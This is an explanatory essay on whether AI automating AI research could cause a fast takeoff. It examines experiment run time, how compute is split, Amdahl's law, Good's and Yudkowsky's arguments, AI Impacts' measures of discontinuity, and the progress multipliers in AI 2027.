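# Can AI research speed up without a fast takeoff? Models that count the time experiments take

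## How AI research is done, and which parts AI speeds up

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper to run or safer. A handful of companies, known as frontier laboratories, develop the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers think of changes to the way a model learns, write the code, and train models on specialised chips to find out which changes help. Until recently, people came up with all of the ideas and wrote nearly all of the code. AI systems now write much of the code, and the laboratories plan to automate more of the research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic describes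 AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development.

Some analysts expect that an AI able to do all AI research would build a better AI, which would build a better one still, leading to runaway progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this hypothesis in detail. Others expect progress to speed up and then reach a limit, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments, which need chips and time however quickly the code is written. Judging between these views requires knowing what AI research consists of.

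### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would reason better if its training text contained more worked solutions to mathematics problems. A laboratory has more ideas than it can test, so somebody first has to judge whether to use its chips on this one. Researchers call skill at that judgement *research taste*. AI systems have started to help even with this. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and in some cases beat human experts.

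Next, the researcher designs a test. To keep it cheap, she plans to train a small model twice, once on the usual text and once on the new mixture, with nothing else changed. Somebody has to find or generate the worked solutions, write the code that blends them into the training data, and debug it. AI already does a lot of this. By early 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI generated half of the new code at Google, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was describing very strong engineers who handed over almost all of their coding. AI models also write training data, which in this example could mean the worked solutions themselves. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball assumes that much of AI research reduces to this sort of software engineering: finding optimisations in complicated programs, and building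 and testing experiments. If he is right, an AI that codes well already has most of the skills a useful research assistant needs.

Then the researcher starts the run and waits. With a small model, the run may only involve executing the code. A large run uses many machines at once, and somebody has to divide the work among them, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in during the run. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could help monitor and troubleshoot runs, though they find little data on how well this works. The *experiment run time* is the calendar time from the start of an experiment to its result. It may be hours for a small model and weeks for a large one.

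When the run ends, the researcher has to work out whether the new mixture helped, on which problems, and whether the model got worse at something else. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns across many runs, and the patterns they find can suggest the next idea.

Some improvements fade as models grow, so after a good result in a small model, the researcher repeats the comparison in progressively larger ones. Each repetition takes more chips than the last, and usually more time. The final test may be a *near-frontier experiment*, which is run at close to the scale of the largest current models. Ideas that survive go into the recipe for the next model, along with the survivors from other teams. Two changes that each worked alone can interfere with each other, so the combination needs its own tests. The industry calls experiments that prepare for a big run "derisking runs",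 according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. The laboratory completes these before it commits to the final training run, which produces the model it releases.

### What the chips are for

A laboratory uses its chips to test ideas, to carry out final training runs, and to answer users' requests with finished models, which is called inference. Chip capacity is usually called compute, and the part used to test ideas is *experiment compute*. The three uses compete for the same capacity. Anthropic says in the filing for its stock-market listing that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and that customers want more of it than the company has.

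The same filing has the most recent figures on how a frontier lab divides its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%, and free access to Claude, the company's AI model, took at most another $640 million. The outlet estimates that the rest, at least $5.93 billion or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about 52%, and total spending was much smaller.

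OpenAI seems to have gone the other way, giving R&D a smaller share of its compute in 2025 than in 2024. The reported figures behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show a roughly even split between R&D and serving users in 2025. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

None of these numbers separates experiments from final training runs. The best evidence on that split comes from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took the R&D compute spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' stock listing documents. They then estimated the cost of training each released model from the number of calculations it needed, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed reached in practice, and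 the hourly price of renting the chips. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The figure for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models.

If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of Anthropic's research spending in 2026 as they did at those three companies, its compute bill would divide roughly into up to a third for serving users, 6% to 15% for final training runs, and 51% to 60% for all other research. Experiments account for at most that last share, which also includes artificial data and Claude's use inside the company. The 10% to 23% range also comes from three other firms in earlier years and has wide error bars. But even with a third taken off the last share, experiments would cost Anthropic about as much as serving all of its users.

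Spending also overstates the amount of computing done in experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during research than during a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

Spending on compute is growing very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole first half. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But a run of that size is no longer near the frontier, because the largest models have grown along with the stock of chips. Testing an idea at close to their scale now takes more compute too.

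### Ways to count progress

Broadly, models improve when developers train them with more compute and data, or find better ways to use the compute they have. Forethought uses "software" to mean nearly everything that isn't hardware: a model's internal design, its training procedure, the methods for getting good data, the fine-tuning afterwards, and the programs that let the model use tools or work in several steps. *Software progress* is improvement from these sources. The worked solutions in the example above would count if they improved the model.

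Some software progress is a gain in efficiency, where a new system does what an old one did with less compute. This is fairly easy to measure by picking a level of performance and comparing how much compute it took to reach it in different years. Forethought cites an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Progress is much harder to measure when a system does something its predecessors couldn't do at all. ChatGPT, for example, began as a version of an existing model, GPT-3.5, modified to be good at conversation, and it is not obvious how to quantify that improvement. The two kinds of progress also overlap, since a laboratory that can train more efficiently usually uses the saved compute to train a more capable model.

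*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory has twice as many chips as last year and its algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Hyperdimensional reports that Amodei speaks of a "compute multiplier" and has put the gain from human research at about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's physical compute also quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A laboratory with both rates of growth would increase its effective compute sixteenfold each year. That is four doublings, two of which would come from software progress.

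Ball gives a rough rule that if one tenfold increase in effective compute takes a model from 90% to 99% reliability at some task, the next takes it to 99.9%. On this rule, even steady improvement requires inputs that grow exponentially, and sixteen times the effective compute doesn't make a model sixteen times better. This is why people in the field count in doublings and multiples.

A *capability index* measures how good the models are rather than the inputs used to build them. A single benchmark can't measure further improvement once the best models score near the top of it, so an index combines the results of many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one score per model. This puts models released years apart on the same scale. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AECI in its *Independent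 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. More chips and better software can both raise an index, so a faster rise alone doesn't show that research became more productive. An index also covers only what its benchmarks test.

### What AI shortens and what it leaves alone

The thinking, coding and analysis in the cycle make up *research labour*, whether people or AI systems do them. AI speeds up this part directly. Code that took a researcher a week may take an afternoon, and the charts may be ready minutes after a run ends. Choosing ideas is research labour too, but speed matters less there than being right, since testing a bad idea takes just as many chips however quickly someone came up with it.

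Writing code faster doesn't shorten the run itself. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten near-frontier experiments at a time, each lasting three weeks, and its researchers get an assistant that writes and checks code in minutes. The chips sit idle less often, which is a real gain because research chips lose so much time to debugging and to waiting for the next job. Fewer runs fail because of coding mistakes. But an eleventh experiment still has to wait until one of the ten finishes, and a researcher whose next idea depends on the last result still gets one result every three weeks.

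The number of experiments a lab can run at once and the time each one takes are separate limits. More chips would let the lab run more experiments at once, but would not necessarily make any one of them finish sooner. Forethought also distinguishes the cap on parallel experiments from the months it could take to train each new generation of models. It expects both to slow progress, but argues that better algorithms could make experiments and training runs faster.

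AI labour also needs chips, and a laboratory that wants a hundred thousand automated researchers must have enough to run them all. Every copy of a model that writes research code occupies hardware that could have run an experiment. Anthropic's accounts list the cost of Claude's internal work under the same heading as the research it helps with.

Suppose coding and analysis took almost no time, but experiments still needed as many chips and weeks as they do now. Research as a whole might then go ten times as fast, twice as fast, or hardly faster than before. A separate question is whether the better models this research produced would give the next round a larger speedup than the last.

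## Acceleration, runaway growth and sudden jumps are different things

Suppose a laboratory's effective compute doubles four times a year, and AI assistance then speeds up its research. The simplest outcome is a one-time rise to eight doublings a year. That would be a large acceleration, since each year would bring as much progress as two years did before, but the pace would not keep rising.

The pace might instead keep rising, with four doublings in the first year, five in the second, six in the third and so on. The laboratory would eventually reach any given level of capability, but it would never have reached all of them.

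But if the gaps between doublings shrink fast enough, there is such a date. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes one version, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computer chips double in speed every two years, and human-level AI systems running on those chips take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The endless series of doublings fits into four years, and speed grows past every finite level within that time. No real chip will be infinitely fast, so something left out of the model, such as a physical limit, has to stop the growth before the end date.

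Finally, there could be a discontinuity, a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The laboratory might find a training method that gives ten years of improvement at once, then go back to four doublings a year.

A *fast takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less. A one-time doubling of the pace wouldn't produce one, because a passage that would have taken ten years would still take five. A sudden jump would produce one only if it was big enough to cover the whole passage. If the pace keeps rising, whether takeoff is fast depends on the pace by the time AI reaches human level. Even runaway growth could take years to cover the passage if AI reached human level early in the process. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "fast" more narrowly, for takeoffs lasting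 minutes to days, and calls one that takes months "moderate".

### Good's explosion and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The classic argument for runaway growth comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good (1962) had earlier imagined machines with which medicine and other fields "would make giant strides every month".

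The argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. The machine might need ten years to design its successor. Or each improvement might be half the size of the last, and then all of them would total only twice the first.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute starts by separating an intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled a world in which computers run copies of human brains, and found that the economy would double in a matter of months. Yudkowsky doesn't count this extremely fast growth as an intelligence explosion, because nobody in Hanson's model is smarter than a human. He wants to know whether an improvement in thinking ability yields enough further improvement to keep the process going.

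Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. He calls the AI equivalent a "fizzle", in which each round of self-improvement gains less than the one before. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which growth gradually shifts to a higher rate. An "explosion" requires k to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short.

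The first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the length of a round matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction would have died out without them. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. That is 1,200 times as fast, with the same return per round. The doubling time is constant in both cases, so an explosion in this sense doesn't need an end date like the one in the speed explosion. Yudkowsky similarly notes that a hundredfold return on an investment in a year is much worse than 0.1% an hour, which compounds to more than six-thousandfold over the year.

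Yudkowsky considers whether slow experiments might limit the pace of AI progress as the late neutrons limit the pace of a chain reaction. He gives the example of astronomers, who would still have to wait for telescope time if they thought twice as fast. He replies that a rational agent would put its effort into whatever was holding it up, but grants that better instruments take longer to build than better code, so the delay could be real. He expects that an AI might spend some time waiting on the physical world, but that the wait wouldn't look very long from outside. He gives no measurements for this. His broader case for large returns rests mainly on human evolution and on how far human minds fall short of the best possible design, neither of which shows how long a training run takes.

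### Measuring takeoff by world output, and jumps by years

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in a way that people could check against the world. In AI Impacts' wording, there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it does. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even the "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards.

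Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that this slow version is more likely. He expects someone to work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very capable AI first, and that version would already transform the economy. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which he expects AI that brings 50% growth a year to come before AI that brings 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. The post adds that the length of the gap is not essential to the definition. Progress would still be continuous if the gap were short, so whether progress is continuous is a separate question from whether it is fast.

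AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by converting the jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

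AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends and found that 20 had a sudden jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve had at least one large jump that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. But AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. Neither of the two AI trends in the set had a jump of ten years or more. Chess program ratings had none between 1984 and 2018, and the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition was smaller than that.

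Progress can also speed up without a jump. Land speed records had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress when measured against a single straight-line trend. But their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

The ten-year threshold is very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. At four doublings of effective compute a year, ten years of progress is a trillionfold increase. A sudden jump worth three years of progress would multiply effective compute by about 4,000 and still not count as even a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for a large jump around the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), but leaves the question open.

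### A stage that takes twelve months

To see how experiment time affects these shapes, suppose one stage of AI progress, meaning a fixed number of doublings of effective compute, takes twelve months. Six months go to research labour ("thinking" for short) and six to waiting for experiments. Each stage produces better AI, which shortens the next one.

If both halves shrink by 20% per stage, the second stage takes 9.6 months and the third 7.7. When each term in a series is a fixed fraction of the one before, the total is the first term divided by one minus that fraction. Infinitely many stages would therefore take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, or five years.

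If only the thinking time shrinks, the thinking across infinitely many stages adds up to 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months. But every stage still needs six months of experiments, so completing all of them would take forever. The pace can at most double. Cutting the thinking time to zero overnight would get the laboratory to that limit sooner but wouldn't raise it.

Now suppose the thinking time shrinks by 20% per stage and the experiment time by only 5%. The thinking still adds up to 30 months, but the experiments add up to 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 months, for a total of 150. Runaway growth happens again, but seven and a half years later than when both halves shrank by 20%.

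| Length in months | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 5 | Stage 10 | Stage 20 | All stages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves shrink by 20% | 12 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Only thinking shrinks, by 20% | 12 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 | no limit |
| Thinking shrinks by 20%, experiments by 5% | 12 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 150 |

Experiment time prevents a fast takeoff only if it has a minimum that no improvement in AI can reduce, and that minimum is long. It isn't enough for experiments to be slow, or to speed up less than coding does. If the experiments in each stage of progress take at least six months, ten stages take at least five years. With a minimum of one week, ten stages could take ten weeks, which would be a fast takeoff if they covered the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI.

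In an intermediate case, stages keep getting shorter, but by a smaller percentage each time. If they took 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and in general 12 months divided by the number of the stage, their length would have no floor and the pace would rise without limit. But there would be no end date by which the laboratory had completed infinitely many stages. A hundred stages would take about five years and a thousand about seven and a half.

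The percentages are invented. The real ones depend on the returns to research (how much software improves when research effort doubles) and on whether laboratories can learn as much from smaller or fewer experiments.

### Why a smooth curve can feel sudden

When both halves shrink by 20% at each stage, the first ten stages take 54 months and the next ten take less than six. The rate of shrinkage is the same throughout, including at stage ten. But if AI reached human level at stage ten and became far superhuman by stage twenty, people would live through a fast takeoff with no discontinuity.

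Growth can be continuous and still very steep, which *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates with the face of Mount Everest. The post is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People have called this a slow takeoff, but Davidson considers that label a misnomer.

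Progress can also look more sudden in the economy than in the laboratory. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may have little effect on world output until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the world economy and grows fourfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. World output then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. Over the four years before that last one, it grew by less than 80%. Output therefore doubled in one year without first having doubled over four years, which fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

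### What a doubled pace is compatible with

In the twelve-month example, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic corresponds to a stage of about six months. If both halves shrink by 20%, the laboratory reaches that pace at stage four, and all the remaining stages fit into the following two years. If experiments shrink by only 5%, it reaches that pace at stage seven, and the remaining stages take seven and a half years. If experiments don't shrink at, all stages can't get shorter than six months, so the pace is already about as high as it will ever be. A one-time gain, such as every researcher getting a good coding assistant in the same year, could produce the same measurement. A doubled pace is nowhere near a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, because two years of progress in one year puts a laboratory only one year ahead of trend.

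*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the doubling METR found led influential observers to expect self-improving AI sooner. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Even that forecast allows for about three years between the two. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour tasks with automatically checkable answers, which developers train their models to do well. He doubts that gains on such tasks carry over to the other abilities that self-improvement would need. If he is right, part of the doubling may not contribute to the next round of research.

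A larger acceleration would be more informative. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration before there was any doubling to explain. It asked whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR defined the growth between an older model and a newer one as how many times more compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would judge when two models have the same economic value.

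The median probability was 20% among eight experts on AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions. METR then asked them to suppose that AI was beating human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The medians are only a rough guide, because there were just 18 participants and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

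The survey question covers only two years, so a threefold acceleration could also turn out to be a one-time rise. But it would rule out the case above in which experiments take up half of each stage and can't be shortened, because the pace then can't more than double. A laboratory that sustained triple its old pace must have shortened its experiments or needed fewer of them per stage, unless they took up less than a third of its time to begin with.

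## The research cycle with experiment time included

In the twelve-month example, experiments took up half of each stage, so the pace could at most double however fast the thinking became. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Amdahl was concerned with computers that divide a calculation among many processors. Some steps can only happen one after another, and extra processors don't shorten them. The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the example of a task in which such steps make up 5%. However many processors work on the rest, the task can go at most 20 times as fast.

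The same reasoning works for any job in which one part speeds up and another doesn't. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a share p of it become s times faster. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If AI did 90% of a job instantly, the job would go ten times as fast. Near the limit, further gains in s add very little. When p is one half, raising s from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up only from 1.82 times to 1.98 times.

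The formula assumes that the job keeps the same steps in the same order, but a laboratory can change the job by running experiments in parallel or by running different ones.

### A ten-week experiment

Suppose an experiment takes ten weeks, five of research labour and five of run time, and AI makes the labour ten times faster. The labour now takes half a week and the run still takes five, so the experiment takes 5.5 weeks. A researcher who does one experiment at a time, because each depends on the last result, gets results 1.8 times as often.

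Most teams prepare the next experiment while one is running, so their own labour limits how many they can complete. Before the speed-up, each experiment takes five weeks of the team's work, so the team completes 0.2 a week. Afterwards, each takes half a week of work, so the team could in principle start two a week and have ten running at any moment.

Now suppose the team can have only three experiments under way at once. Each takes 5.5 weeks from start to finish, so the team completes 3/5.5, or 0.55, a week, which is 2.7 times as many as before. The team spends only about a quarter of its time on them, so speeding up its labour further would hardly help.

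These extra experiments need chips. The team now has an average of 2.7 runs in progress instead of one, so it uses 2.7 times the compute. Some laboratories could get part of this from chips that used to sit idle while code was being debugged. But if the chips were already in constant use, the number of experiments a week is the number of chips divided by the chip-weeks each experiment needs, and it doesn't depend on labour. Such a laboratory gets each result sooner after having the idea, but it runs no more experiments than before.

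### Choosing better experiments

The laboratory whose chips are all in use can still use its faster labour to choose better experiments. Its team can now prepare ten experiments in the time it once needed to prepare one, and run only the most promising.

The gain from choosing experiments well depends on how much they differ in value. Suppose their values follow an exponential distribution, in which most experiments are worth little and a few are worth several times the average. The best of n experiments is then worth, on average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n times as much as the average experiment, or 2.08 times as much for n = 4. A team that can spot the best of four in advance therefore progresses about 2.1 times as fast as one that picks at random, with the same chips and run time. If it spots the best only half the time and otherwise picks at random, it progresses about 1.5 times as fast.

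| Team, with labour ten times faster | Experiments a week | Compute used | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment at a time | 0.1 → 0.18 | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| Overlapping, at most three in hand | 0.2 → 0.55 | 2.7x | 2.7x |
| Chips already full | unchanged | 1x | 1x |
| Chips already full, best of four ideas | unchanged | 1x | 2.1x |
| Overlapping, best of three ideas | 0.2 → 0.55 | 2.7x | 5.0x |

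The last row combines both gains. A team with three experiments in progress has enough spare time to prepare about three candidates for each one it runs, so the two gains multiply to about 5 (2.7 times 1.8).

Choosing better experiments isn't limited by the ceiling in Amdahl's law, because it changes the value of each experiment. But it has diminishing returns. If experiments' values follow an exponential distribution, a fivefold gain takes 83 candidates per run and a tenfold gain takes more than 12,000. If values were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, even perfect choice could yield at most twice the average. Choice would matter much more if a few experiments were worth far more than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a common model for such lopsided quantities, the best of a thousand experiments is worth 28 times the average, compared with 7.5 times under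 the exponential distribution.

### Lifland's simulation

A fuller model would include experiments that vary in length and value, and AI that improves as they succeed. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, coded one in early 2024. The group later published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within about a year. *Pseudocode for the model* describes how Lifland's simulation works.

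The simulation begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has its own times, in weeks, for designing the experiment, designing the software, programming it, running the experiment and analysing the results. Each also has an expected value, the factor by which it would multiply the efficiency of the laboratory's algorithms. The simulation draws all these numbers at random from lognormal distributions, which produce many ordinary values and a few very large ones.

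The simulation represents the whole company as ten research teams. Whenever a team finishes a piece of work, the simulation checks whether one of its experiments has stopped running. If so, the team analyses it and the company gains efficiency. This gain and growth in the stock of chips raise effective compute, which speeds up every part of the next experiment except the run itself. A separate setting for monitoring multiplies the run time. It starts at 1 and falls as AI improves. If AI could cut it to 0.8, for instance by stopping hopeless runs early, a five-week run would take four weeks.

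If no results are waiting and fewer than three experiments are running, the team starts another. A team with research taste T draws T experiments from the pool at random and picks the one with the highest expected gain per week of its own labour, so a taste of 4 gives the best-of-four rule above. With the run times of the ten-week example, a team running three experiments at once can finish at most 0.6 a week, even if labour takes no time. That is three times the original rate, and any further gain has to come from taste or monitoring.

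The simulation doesn't account for the chips each experiment uses. Instead, it limits each team to three experiments. That limit stays the same however many chips the company buys, though according to a note it should probably rise. Runs don't get longer as the models grow, and teams ignore how long a run will take when they choose experiments. All the teams have the same research taste. Every success permanently multiplies efficiency, although Lifland's working notes cover ideas that replace earlier ones or work better in combination.

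A larger problem is that Lifland wrote a schedule by hand for how much labour speeds up as AI improves. He tuned the other constants so that a typical run without automation looked roughly right. Whether progress takes off in the simulation would therefore depend heavily on numbers he had to guess.

He doesn't seem to have published any results. The pseudocode document has only a placeholder where the takeaways should go. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the *AI 2027* supplement covering this period, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) write that the approach is promising but that they hadn't found time to explore it in detail. They based the scenario's forecast on a simpler calculation.

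### The multipliers in AI 2027

That calculation uses four milestones. A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

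For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that, with a fixed stock of chips, one week of research with AI brings as much software progress as five weeks without it. They also estimate how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI. They then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way, to get the calendar time.

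| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next | Forecast calendar time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | | |

These are medians, and the ranges behind them are enormous. For the 95 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million.

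Still, the medians show how much depends on the multipliers. The gaps add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into about one year. If experiments kept the multiplier at 25 from the second milestone on, that research would take about five years. If they kept it at 5 throughout, it would take nearly 24 years, and there would be no fast takeoff even though research was going five times as fast as humans could manage alone.

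Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for experiment time. They guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, and say that waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would then become the bottlenecks. They reach their 5x estimate by considering how much abundant coding labour could improve the use of chips. Running smaller experiments where possible might give a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so might avoiding bugs and stopping failed runs early. More elaborate experiments might give a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share blind spots.

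The largest factor, 1.5 to 3, comes from moving chips between projects. A laboratory normally divides its chips among several teams, because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Once coding is nearly instant, the laboratory can give all its chips to the most valuable project. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a team with five times its usual chips would then work about five times as fast, whereas before it might have worked only 1.5 times as fast. This speedup requires either that runs finish sooner on more chips or that a team learns as much from five runs side by side as from five in a row. The factors multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

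For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high, so they used surveys instead. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that with a tenth of the compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, arguing that frontier research depends more on compute. They then extended it to researchers who work 30 times faster and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. They calculated that such researchers would keep 22% of the thirtyfold gain and progress seven times as fast. (Their formula actually gives 26%, or nearly eight times, which changes little.) With further guesses for the number of copies, their skill and their lack of diversity, they reached a total of 26x.

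In a more direct survey, five current or former employees of frontier companies were asked to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They estimated that this 900 times as much research labour would speed up overall AI progress about fivefold on average, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average because the multiplier counts only software, and about half of current progress comes from bigger training runs. They then multiply by 2.5 because every AI would match the best researcher, which gives 24x. The two results agree well, but both use the same factor of 2.5 and rely on a few people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

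The increase from 25x to 250x comes entirely from research taste. In their survey of eight researchers and engineers, the median answer implied that a company where everyone had the best people's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one with median taste. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, so its taste would multiply progress by 3.25 squared, or about 10.

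### Newman's objection and the replies

The software engineer Steve Newman disputed these numbers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He argued that speed-ups in the thousands are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of AI research, and that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter at a factor of two. In the discussion below the post, he gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research as a whole can go at most 100 times as fast, however good AI is at the other 190.

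Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler form of this objection in their forecast. They imagined an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, and assumed that carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two, yet progress could more than double if the chosen experiments were good enough. The best-of-four team is a numerical example of the same effect. Newman accepted that choosing better experiments can make up for some slow steps, but not that it can make up for all of them, since research also includes activities such as collecting data and evaluating models. He also expected AI to develop good judgement about experiments well after the ability to carry them out.

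Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be at least as good as the best humans at every activity that would otherwise hold up the research. If AI is still poor at ten essential activities, the laboratory hasn't reached the milestone. And an AI that does those ten only as well as people still does them 30 times faster. Greenblatt compared the case with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no experiments. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed, would surely make progress more than a thousand times as fast.

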